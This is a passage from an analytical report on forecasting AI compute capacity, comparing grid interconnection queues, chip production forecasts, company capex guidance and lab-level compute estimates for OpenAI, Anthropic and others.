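A low figure in these records can mean that projects failed to open, that open sites draw less power than they requested, or that much of the load is not AI. Take a hypothetical utility with ten requests for 300 MW each, all due by the end of the year.

| Type | Requests | Requested (MW) | Sites energized | Requested by energized sites (MW) | Metered peak (MW) |
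|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centers | 5 | 1,500 | 4 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Crypto mines | 3 | 900 | 1 | 300 | 240 |
| Factories | 2 | 600 | 1 | 300 | 60 |
| Total | 10 | 3,000 | 6 | 1,800 | 900 |

Six of the ten projects were energized. These six drew 900 MW, half of the 1,800 MW they had requested. AI data centers used 600 MW, or two-thirds, of the power drawn.

Suppose a forecaster starts with the 1,500 MW of AI projects. The correct energization rate is 80%, because four of the five opened. Using the queue's 60% gives 900 MW instead of 1,200 MW. Multiplying by all three ratios gives 300 MW, half of what the AI sites were drawing. The last ratio should not be applied, since the starting list contains no crypto mines or factories.

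The forecaster's choice between 1,200 MW and 600 MW depends on why the meter reading is low. If half the chips have not arrived, 600 MW is closer to the usable capacity. If the developers requested twice the power they needed, all the planned chips may already be running. Both cases can produce the same meter reading, so the forecaster would need a chip count to tell them apart.

### Why a queue's rate rarely fits an AI forecast

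Crypto mining makes the Texas record especially hard to apply to AI. Many miners came to Texas before the AI boom, so they probably make up a larger share of the operating load than of the new requests. They can also shut down quickly when electricity is expensive, which lowers a monthly peak even though their equipment is still installed. A realization rate based on past large loads may therefore mostly reflect mining.

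Duplicate requests cause a different problem, because a queue's rate has to be low enough to remove them, but a forecaster working from company announcements may have removed them already. If the campus with four requests opens on time, the right rate is 25% for the queue and 100% for the announcement.

A project that moves to another grid also counts as a failure in the queue it leaves. If a developer withdraws a request in Texas and builds the same campus in Ohio, only a forecast for Texas should drop the capacity. As with the Abilene expansion, a forecast of the world's compute stock should keep it, with a new date if the move causes a delay.

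Grid operators' records can miss capacity that is powered on site. Facilities with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's interconnection process, so a developer that stops waiting for a connection and installs gas turbines may disappear from the queue while its data center goes ahead. A site that takes 300 MW from the grid and generates another 700 MW could appear as a 300 MW project. The missing capacity could be large, since sites that generate some or all of their own power account for nearly half of the capacity on Sightline Climate's list.

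A queue's realization rate suits forecasts that start from that same queue and use the same kind of project and deadline. For a list of named AI campuses, the queue is more useful as evidence about each one. A signed agreement should raise the estimated chance of completion, and a missing study should push back the expected date, particularly in Texas, where a project left out of Batch Zero has to wait for a later batch.

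## Chip supply models and chip orders

A forecaster can also estimate future compute from chip supply rather than from data-center pledges or grid requests. They estimate how many AI chips the world's factories can make by a given date, then check whether there will be enough power and money to run them. This method suits forecasts of the world's compute stock, because a failed pledge does not change how many chips the factories make. It is much less useful for predicting which company or site will have the chips.

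### The scarcest input

Three inputs limit usable compute, and the scarcest one sets the total:

Usable H100e = the smallest of (chips delivered and installed, chips the energized space can run, chips the buyers can pay for)

Chip supply, energized data center space and funding must be measured in the same unit and for the same date. Suppose a cloud company pledges 3 GW of GB200 capacity, or about 3 million H100e. By the forecast date, its suppliers can deliver 2.4 million H100e, it has energized space for 2.0 million, and it has raised money for 2.5 million. It can run only 2.0 million, so the discount on the pledge is one-third. Opening another 1 GW building would add only 0.4 million, because the company would then run out of chips.

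Uncertainty about chip supply and data center space lowers the capacity a company can expect to run. Suppose a company has an equal chance of getting 1 million or 3 million H100e of chips, and an independent, equal chance of having space for 1 million or 3 million. It can run 3 million only if both turn out high, which has a 25% chance, and otherwise it runs 1 million. The expected total is therefore 1.5 million, a quarter less than the 2 million average for each input.

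Adding up chips and space across companies can hide a similar shortfall. If one company has chips for 3 million H100e and space for 1 million, and another has the reverse, their combined chips and space each total 4 million, but they can run only 2 million unless one rents space or chips from the other.

### How AI 2027 forecasts chip production

Dean's compute forecast, published with AI 2027 in April 2025, multiplies two growth rates. In the forecast, chip efficiency, meaning compute per unit of chip area, grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, and the total area of AI chips produced grows by a factor of 1.65. Annual production of AI compute therefore grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year.

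The efficiency rate is a historical trend from Epoch AI, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. Dean expected a Rubin chip to perform six times as many operations as an H100 on 2.4 times the area. That is a gain of 2.5 times per unit of area over three years, which matches a rate of about 1.35 times a year.

To forecast chip production, Dean looked for the slowest step. In 2023, AI chips used at most about 3% of TSMC's capacity on its two most advanced manufacturing processes, so Dean thought a shortage of silicon wafers was very unlikely before 2028. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory were tighter. TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity by a factor of 1.6 each year, and the memory maker SK Hynix projected similar growth in demand. Dean expected both to grow faster than this, doubling each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gives annual production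 growth of roughly 1.65 times. Without that adjustment, forecast production in 2027 would be almost 80% higher.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area produced, in H100-sized chips | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| H100e per H100-sized chip | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| H100e produced | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Stock at year end (H100e) | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
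| Power needed at year end | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

The stock grows by slightly less than production in some years, probably because Dean assumes that chips last about four years.

This calculation produces estimates of power demand and spending but doesn't include limits on either. Dean estimated that AI data centers in the United States would need about 50 GW by the end of 2027, around 3.5% of the country's projected power capacity, and that worldwide spending on AI data centers would reach $1 trillion that year. The power estimate makes a national electricity shortage seem avoidable, but it doesn't show whether particular campuses will have substations and grid connections in time.

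### Counting the chips companies have sold

To test a production forecast, we need a count of actual chips, which most companies do not publish. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by splitting its AI hardware revenue among chip models, based on Nvidia's earnings commentary, and dividing each model's share by its estimated price. The price estimate is a large source of error. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 sells for $33,000 to $42,000, so $10 billion of GB200 revenue could mean 238,000 to 303,000 chips.

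Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given figures that help check Epoch AI's model. He said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 6 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. Huang was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. If each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e, the model's total is about 7% below Huang's.

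Estimates for other companies are less certain. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. Most of its 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

### How the forecast has done

Dean and Epoch AI define an H100e in almost the same way. Dean multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, while Epoch AI compares speeds at 8 bits, and the two methods give the same ratio for most chips. Dean also sets a threshold that excludes the weakest chips, including two that Epoch AI counts, Google's TPU v5e and Nvidia's H20. According to Epoch AI's chip-by-chip data, those two added only about 0.4 million H100e in 2024.

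The date of the count makes a larger difference. Epoch AI's later count for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100e, so Dean's forecast of 18 million was 10% too low. The forecast would look too high against Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which gave a world total of more than 15 million in January 2026, but Nvidia's sales data then ran only to October. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments of about 4.5 million for the fourth quarter. Subtracting these from the later count leaves 15.5 million, so the January figure probably left out most of that quarter.

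That is a good result for a forecast made nine months ahead, but partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from 4 million H100e at the end of 2023, while Epoch AI's data for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million. Their figures for Nvidia's 2023 sales are close (1.2 million and 1.1 million). Most of the gap comes from the other parts of Dean's total, which are 2 million H100e assumed to exist before 2023 and 0.8 million from other chip designers. Epoch AI's data leave out sales before 2022 and some designers before 2024, so the true gap is smaller.

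The second error was underestimating growth. Dean forecast that the stock would grow by a factor of 2.1 in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. If growth stays above Dean's rate, the forecast will fall further below the actual stock.

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, finds that quarterly additions double every nine months, which is equivalent to growth of about 2.5 times a year. The table extends the 4.5 million H100e of late 2025 at that rate to give a rough estimate for later years. The last two columns leave out chips sold in the final quarter and the final two quarters, respectively, to allow for installation.

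| Year end | AI 2027 forecast | Sold | Running, one-quarter lag | Running, two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million | 12 million |
| 2026 (extrapolated) | 40 million | 53 million | 42 million | 33 million |
| 2027 (extrapolated) | 100 million | 135 million | 107 million | 85 million |

Two other figures support the 2026 row. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity grew 2.6 times over a year, which would take 20 million H100e to 52 million. According to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, shipments of Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom supplies, rose from about 1 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. That is also growth of about 2.6 times a year. However, all three figures come from Epoch AI's sales data, so they could share an error.

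Dean's forecast therefore looks too low for chips made but about right for chips running, which is the count that matters for training. The 2027 row is much less certain because it assumes sales keep growing at the same rate for two years. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

### 10 GW or 30 GW

The forecast did much worse on power. Dean expected AI data centers to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that all the chips sold by then would need about 30 GW. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about overheads. Dean assumed 1,000 W for each H100, including its share of the data center. Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power of 700 W by 2.5 to get 1,750 W.

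In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gave a much lower figure for the power requirement, more than 10 GW. This was the rated power of the chips alone, before servers, networking and cooling, but the article did not mention that.

Dividing Epoch AI's 30 GW by 2.5 gives 12 GW of rated chip power, which is consistent with "over 10 GW", especially since the 30 GW figure includes an extrapolation for late 2025. The two figures therefore describe nearly the same chips, and the 30 GW figure can be compared with the facility power in data-center announcements. Its main weakness is the 2.5 multiplier, which Epoch AI based on a data center full of GB200 servers. Epoch AI's general guidance is that a data center draws roughly twice its chips' rated power, which would give 24 GW.

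Neither number measures how much capacity was running. If a fifth of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was not yet installed, the chips in use would have needed between 24 and 30 GW at Epoch AI's multiplier. Power would fall by less than a fifth because the uninstalled chips were the newest, which deliver more compute per watt.

### A slower path to 2031

The Europe 2031 group, which wrote a scenario about Europe's position in AI, starts from the same 30 GW in its *Compute Forecast* and estimates that the world will have about 370 GW of AI compute by 2031. It expects annual growth to fall from about 2.2 times today to 1.25 times in 2031, mainly because of limits on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips.

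According to the group, the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, had estimated in 2025 that the world would reach 435 GW by 2030. The new projection reaches 370 GW a year later, in 2031, so comparing the two totals directly understates the reduction. At growth of 1.25 times a year, 370 GW in 2031 implies about 300 GW in 2030, 31% below the earlier estimate. Dean had already expected wafer production to become a limit after 2027.

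The group checks its total against the number of EUV lithography machines. It assumes there will be about 700 by 2031, building on an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. If the machines made only AI chips from 2026 onward, they could produce enough for 780–870 GW. If half their capacity went to AI, they could produce enough for 390–430 GW, slightly more than the group's exact total of 373 GW.

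This check shows that 373 GW is physically possible, but AI's 50% share is an assumption. The world already had about 30 GW, so the machines would need to supply another 343 GW, or 39–44% of their maximum output. If phones, computers and other products left only 30% for AI, the new chips would amount to 234–261 GW and the forecast would be too high. The check also counts all six years of production, though some chips made in 2026 and 2027 may have been retired by the end of 2031. Those early years contribute the least.

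Growth in compute would slow less than growth in gigawatts, because chips keep getting more efficient. If work per watt rises 1.26-fold a year, the rate Dean uses, a gigawatt of new chips in 2031 would provide four times as much compute as one at the end of 2025.

The Europe 2031 group says its lower path agrees with a forthcoming update from the AI Futures Project. That update does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026, so the agreement adds little evidence for now.

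### From an order to a running chip

Production forecasts estimate what chip factories could make, while orders indicate what buyers have committed to buy. Suppliers and their customers often announce a large multiyear total before signing binding orders for part of it.

Announced capacity can differ widely from contracted chip orders. Hock Tan, chief executive of Broadcom, which helps Google, OpenAI and Meta develop their own AI chips, told investors that a 10 GW agreement with OpenAI, running to 2029, included a contractual commitment for 1.3 GW in 2027 (MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*). A forecaster who spread the 10 GW evenly over 2027, 2028 and 2029 would expect 3.3 GW in 2027, about two and a half times the contracted amount. This gap is not a delay, because the companies had not promised an even schedule, and OpenAI may still buy the rest on time.

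Meta's agreement with Broadcom covers 3 GW through the end of 2028. Broadcom had received an order for 1 GW of that, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2027. If it delivered that gigawatt evenly over twelve months from July 2027, half would arrive by the end of 2027. If installation took three months, only 0.25 GW would be running by then, or 8% of the announced total.

Buyers also need to pay for what they order. Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. When it reported third-quarter results, Broadcom had closed the first $35 billion, for a 1 GW Anthropic project already under way (CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*). If the remaining 19 GW cost the same per gigawatt, the partners would still have to raise about $665 billion. A forecaster could treat the first gigawatt as financed and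 give the rest a lower probability that depends on credit conditions.

A cancelled order affects the world total less than the buyer's, because the supplier can usually sell scarce chips to someone else. Chips built for one market are an exception. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export rules for China, and a US ban stopped those sales in April 2025. H20s had brought in $4.6 billion that spring, about 13% of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware. At the prices Epoch AI uses, that revenue represents about 400,000 chips, which equal only about 60,000 H100e because the H20 is much slower than the H100. The dollar value of lost orders can therefore be a poor measure of the compute lost.

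Delays to a new chip can matter more than cancellations. A million Rubin chips would provide about 8.8 million H100e at the speed Nvidia lists, compared with 2.5 million for a million GB200s. If Rubin were delayed and Nvidia shipped a million GB200s in its place, buyers would receive 6.3 million fewer H100e that quarter. Nvidia has started shipping Rubin but had recognized no revenue from it by the end of July 2026. This isn't evidence of a delay, because Dean expects mass production in late 2026.

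Epoch AI's sales figures cover chips that are delivered and ready to install, and its estimates of chips in use generally assume a lag of about one quarter after sale. Because sales are growing quickly, the most recent quarter makes up about a fifth of all compute ever sold. A one-quarter lag therefore discounts the total by about 20%, even if every data center opens on time. A forecaster who has already allowed 150 days for fitting out a building should not subtract this lag as well.

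### Are chips waiting for power?

If chips regularly sat in storage, a supply model would overestimate usable compute. The best-known evidence that this happens is Satya Nadella's statement that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in. But at Abilene, the first buildings had power before their server racks arrived. The Europe 2031 group thinks the supply chain is already making chips at close to its maximum rate, regardless of where they go, which would make chips scarcer than power worldwide.

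Epoch AI's lag is an assumption, and nobody appears to publish a worldwide count of uninstalled chips to check it against. A rough test is to compare the power new chips need with the capacity data centers are adding. With a one-quarter lag, the extrapolation above implies that 26 million H100e will start operating during 2026. At about 1 million H100e per gigawatt, the figure for GB200s, they would need about 26 GW. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022, which implies that about 19 GW of this power would be needed there. Goldman Sachs expected the country to add almost 14 GW of data-center capacity in 2026, not all of it for AI.

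This comparison suggests that limited power could be delaying chip deployment. Assuming a two-quarter lag lowers the US requirement to about 15 GW, much closer to Goldman Sachs' figure. But other factors could also explain the gap. Some new chips replace older servers in existing buildings, Goldman Sachs may have missed some sites, and the sales figures for 2026 are extrapolated. The comparison therefore supports giving the longer lag some weight, but it doesn't establish that millions of chips are idle.

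Whether chips or data-center space will be scarcer in 2027 depends heavily on Rubin's share of new compute. With a one-quarter lag, about 65 million H100e would come online during the year. They would need about 65 GW if they were all GB200s, 19 GW if they were all Rubin chips, and 42 GW if the compute were split evenly between the two. SemiAnalysis forecasts more than 50 GW of new data-center capacity in 2027, while Brad Gerstner's guess was about 25 GW. With an even split, chips would be scarcer under SemiAnalysis's forecast, while space would be scarcer under Gerstner's guess.

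### The IEA's outlook

The IEA was more cautious in 2026, finding that supply chain bottlenecks were making very rapid near-term growth less likely, despite booming investment and a fast-growing list of projects. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory had developed over the previous six months, and the agency expected it to last through at least the end of 2027. It also warned that data centers had become too expensive for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so a change in investors' mood could slow construction.

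The IEA did not lower its central projection much. It still expects data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 485 TWh of 2025, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling. A forecaster can therefore use the finding to reduce the probability of very fast growth before 2028 without cutting the middle estimate as much. A supply model such as Dean's, which limits production to what the available memory allows, may already include some of that reduction.

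The IEA's projection for 2030 is far below the chip-based ones. It projects that data centers of every kind will use 950 TWh that year, an average of 108 GW. The Europe 2031 path implies about 300 GW of AI capacity in 2030, which would draw an average of 210 GW if it ran at 70% of its maximum. Either the IEA is greatly underestimating demand for electricity, or the world will install and run far fewer chips than even the slower supply forecast projects. The IEA says heavier use of AI and investment in relieving the bottlenecks could raise demand above its projection, but mainly after 2030.

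## What companies disclose about delivery and use

A supply model estimates how much compute the world could have. To forecast one lab's training runs, we also need to know who receives that compute, when it arrives and how much of it the lab sets aside for training. Companies disclose some of this in earnings calls, contracts and investor documents. The largest cloud companies have generally spent more than they first forecast, although some of their smaller suppliers have delivered late.

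### Spending forecasts and outcomes

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now spend most of theirs on data centers, and they give investors capex forecasts, called guidance. The table compares the first guidance for each year with the outcome, using the midpoint where a company gave a range. Meta's 2024 guidance comes from Meta (2024). The 2024 outcome and 2025 guidance come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), and the 2025 outcomes come from its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The 2026 figures come from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

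| Company and year | First guidance | Outcome or latest guidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | $30–37 billion | $39.2 billion | +17% |
| Amazon, 2025 | $105 billion | $134.7 billion | +28% |
| Google, 2025 | $75 billion | $91.5 billion | +22% |
| Meta, 2025 | $60–65 billion | $72.2 billion | +16% |
| Amazon, 2026 | $200 billion | $220 billion (October) | +10% |
| Google, 2026 | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion (October) | +11% |
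| Meta, 2026 | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion (October) | +12% |

Microsoft is missing because it did not give a calendar-year forecast at the start of these years. Even forecasts made late in the year have been too low. In October 2024, Amazon expected to spend $75 billion that year, but it spent $83.9 billion.

The main evidence that a uniform discount can be too large is that the three companies together spent more in 2025 than they first forecast. Their first forecasts add up to about $243 billion. A forecaster who had taken 30% off would have expected $170 billion, but the companies spent $298 billion.

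However, a spending forecast is easier to meet than a construction date. A company that can't get power at one site can spend the money at another, or buy chips before the building is ready. The record also covers only boom years, when rising demand gave companies a reason to spend more than planned.

Spending in 2026 could still fall short of forecasts. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so it needs to spend another $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter to land within its current forecast range, compared with $34.9 billion in the third. If it spent only as much as in the third quarter, it would finish the year at about $121 billion, below even the midpoint of its first forecast.

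### Why more spending need not mean more compute

Part of the increase in planned spending covers higher prices. Meta (2026) raised its spending range by $10 billion in April, mainly because it expected components to cost more. A forecaster using Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power could mistake that increase for about 260 MW of new capacity.

Microsoft's April spending forecast of $190 billion for 2026 included roughly $25 billion for the rising cost of memory and other components, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Without the price increases, the same equipment would have cost about $165 billion.

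Some of the money also pays for capacity that will open in later years. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking and 35% to data centers. A server can be running within months of purchase, but money spent on a building's foundations may not provide compute for a year or two. Amazon's capex also includes warehouses and delivery trucks, and its cloud division, AWS, accounted for 72% of the total in 2025.

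Capex can understate compute too, because companies rent some of what they use. Meta owns only 20% of two data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and will lease the finished buildings. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies, and some of those payments count as operating costs.

Accounting changes can alter a company's capital spending forecast without affecting construction. In July, Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion. The trade publication CFO Dive attributes this to a change in how the company spreads the cost of its buildings, which turned some future leases into operating expenses. The $15 billion cut therefore did not mean that Microsoft had cancelled capacity.

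In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending forecast again, to $170 billion, this time because some outside suppliers would deliver GPU capacity in the first half of 2027 instead of 2026, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). The cut is only 3% of Microsoft's spending, but the delayed capacity could be a larger share of what the company expected to add that quarter.

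Spending and shortages can also rise together. Microsoft spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, more than the $30 billion it had predicted. It was still short of capacity, and by October it no longer expected supply constraints to ease over the following year, Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports.

### Power guidance and deliveries from smaller companies

Guidance in megawatts would be more useful, because prices do not affect it. But forecasters cannot yet calculate a realization rate from CoreWeave's target of 1.7 GW at the end of 2026, which Knuhtsen and colleagues report, because the deadline is a few weeks away.

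CoreWeave's contract with Meta shows how slowly a signed deal can turn into compute. The contract is worth $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had $2 billion of revenue, 65% of it from its two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. No other customer provided more than 10%, so Epoch AI infers that Meta was paying at most $800 million a year, about a third of the eventual rate.

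CoreWeave had promised only that the capacity would start "in 2026", so this is not slippage. But a forecaster who divided the contract evenly over its term would have expected about three times the actual amount at the start.

IREN, another company that rents out AI chips, has delayed its target of reaching an annual rate of more than $4 billion in AI cloud revenue until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). Its latest quarterly revenue of $200 million equals $800 million a year, a fifth of the target. Revenue is an imperfect measure of capacity, because a company can have chips running before customers start paying.

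These cases fit Wang's finding that delays are worse among smaller and newer developers. They also show that a lab relying on a large cloud company still faces this risk, because that company may depend on a smaller supplier.

### OpenAI's capacity

OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, probably measured as IT power. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. With newer chips, its compute grew faster than its power capacity, increasing about fourfold each year.

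Epoch AI checks its estimate of 1.74 million H100e for the end of 2025 against OpenAI's cloud bill. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Converting these totals into a year-end spending rate and dividing by rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, which is 6% lower. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when they give 384,000 and 506,000 H100e.

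OpenAI's pledges are much larger than 1.9 GW. The seven US Stargate sites had more than 9 GW of planned facility power in April 2026, and OpenAI's chip agreement with Broadcom covers 10 GW through 2029. Adding these figures could double-count capacity, because some of the Broadcom chips may go into the Stargate buildings. Dividing 1.9 GW by either figure would not give a realization rate, because OpenAI had not promised most of the pledged capacity for 2025.

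The pledges were also a poor guide to where OpenAI's compute came from. Abilene, the only Stargate campus running at the end of 2025, had 206 MW of IT power, 11% of OpenAI's total. OpenAI rented most of the rest from Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle at other sites.

OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. Epoch AI illustrates this with 12 GW at the end of the year, which would require capacity to grow 2.5 times a year from 1.9 GW. That is slower than the tripling of 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI would have to add about 10 GW over the next two years, compared with the 1.3 GW it added in 2025.

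At that growth rate, capacity doubles roughly every nine months. If everything arrived three months late, OpenAI would have about 9.5 GW at the end of 2027 instead of 12 GW, and if it arrived six months late, 7.6 GW. Whether the forecast refers to facility power or IT power matters about as much as the delay. If it refers to facility power, 12 GW provides only 8.6 to 10 GW of IT power.

Evidence for 2026 suggests OpenAI is on course so far. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have 5–6 GW of capacity by the end of 2026, which it would then need to double in 2027 to stay on course.

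### Anthropic's capacity and the financing question

Anthropic's capacity is less certain. The main figure, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, a competitor with a reason to look larger. Epoch AI converts that figure to 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million, allowing for Anthropic's mix of Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips.

Other evidence gives mixed support. Anthropic spent a reported $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although it had about three-quarters as much power according to the memo. Both could be true if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. The campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A Mississippi site that probably also serves Anthropic brings the total to 500,000–700,000 H100e, not counting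 the Google and Nvidia chips.

In 2026, Anthropic quickly gained capacity without new construction through its deal for Colossus 1, which provided about 280,000 H100e that were already running. That was equal to almost a quarter of its fleet at the end of 2025. The Indiana campus added about 200,000 more in the first half of 2026. In April, Anthropic also agreed to expand with Amazon, which aims to have 1 GW of its Trainium chips online for Anthropic in 2026.

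The new sites will take longer. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds nearly $50 billion of debt funding this program and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and covers most losses on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion lacks this protection, so lenders charge 8.5% on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

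Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover some of the payments if Fluidstack defaults.

This financing raises the probability that the sites will eventually open (p in the earlier formula), but it is much weaker evidence of when. Lenders release the TPU money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If each rack costs about the same, only 70% of the systems will have arrived by then. The 7.75% interest rate on financing for one of the data centers, Lake Mariner in New York, suggests that lenders see some risk of delay.

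The Information, by contrast, described capital as the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out chips and have to borrow heavily to buy them. The two views are compatible if money is available mainly to projects with a strong guarantor. Anthropic's deals are therefore weak evidence about whether a small developer without a famous tenant or Google's backing can raise money.

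The guarantors' finances have also tightened. According to Fitzgerald, the four largest spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow (operating cash left after capex) over the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. Google's was negative in the third quarter, partly because of a fine. Google can still borrow, but if lenders began to doubt the guarantors, many projects could lose funding at once.

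### The labs' share of the world's compute

Most of the world's AI compute is not part of the projects that frontier labs announce. The table shows Epoch AI's central estimates of the compute available to five labs for research, training and serving users. SpaceXAI is xAI's new name after its merger with SpaceX.

| Lab | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 4.5× |
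| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 3.1× |
| Total | 1,464,000 | 6,141,000 | 4.2× |

If chips take one quarter to install, the total is 38% of the roughly 16 million H100e running worldwide at the end of 2025. If installation took two quarters and the labs' figures did not change, the share would rise to about half. OpenAI alone had 10–15%.

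The Google and Meta figures are the least certain, because both companies also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. Google devotes about half its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, which includes outside customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets 46% of Google's running AI compute, with a 90% interval of 32% to 67%.

The labs' share is also rising. Their compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI's compute kept quadrupling each year and the world's kept tripling, OpenAI's share would rise from about 11% to 19% in two years. A forecaster who applied the 2025 share to a world total for the end of 2027 would underestimate OpenAI's compute by 44%, as much as a typical construction discount would remove.

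The labs' compute cannot keep growing faster than the world's total indefinitely. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than world chip production. Epoch AI estimates that capex would then have to more than double every year for the labs' compute to keep quadrupling.

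A lab's share can also fall when its parent company rents capacity to a customer that pays more. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Memphis sites in mid-2026, but the Anthropic deal left around 1.1 million for its own lab. In October, SpaceX was due to start renting Google another 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e. Counting all of Colossus as SpaceXAI's compute would therefore overstate the compute available for its next model, even if every building opened on time.

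### How labs divide their compute

OpenAI used half of its compute for R&D in 2025, and that half amounted to about 900,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of the year. Most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training. Epoch AI roughly estimates Google DeepMind's R&D compute at 1 million H100e, out of 1.58 million in total.

If final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, as Denain and Wu estimate they did in 2024, they used about 5% of its total compute. OpenAI's fleet averaged roughly 900,000 H100e over the year if it grew steadily. At 30% utilization, that fleet could have performed 1.7×10^28 FLOP, and 5% of that is about 8×10^26 FLOP, which would have to cover every model OpenAI finished in 2025.

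Data generation is harder to separate from training. Labs use existing models to write training examples, and during reinforcement learning they also grade and train on the text that models produce. One forecaster might count generating that text as part of the training run, while another might count it as research or data generation, so the two could report different training shares for the same work.

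Serving users competes with all of these. Labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. In spring 2026, Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A late data center could therefore reduce training by more than its share of the fleet if the lab puts customers first, or by less if the lab puts research first. Anthropic's limits are some evidence that labs do not always put customers first, though Anthropic may not have been able to switch its research chips to serving customers quickly.

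### The largest known run compared with the fleet

Grok 4's training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, remains the largest with a well-known public estimate. xAI released the model in July 2025. Colossus 1 had held about 200,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation since February 2025, and xAI also rented perhaps 34,000 H100 equivalents elsewhere. At 30% utilization, that fleet could have performed 1.1×10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Training Grok 4 would have used 46% of the fleet's capacity over that period, or 28% over 150 days.

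Those shares are uncertain. If utilization averaged 15% because of reinforcement learning, the run would have taken twice as much of the fleet's time. xAI also had fewer users to serve than OpenAI, so it could put an unusually large part of its fleet into one model.

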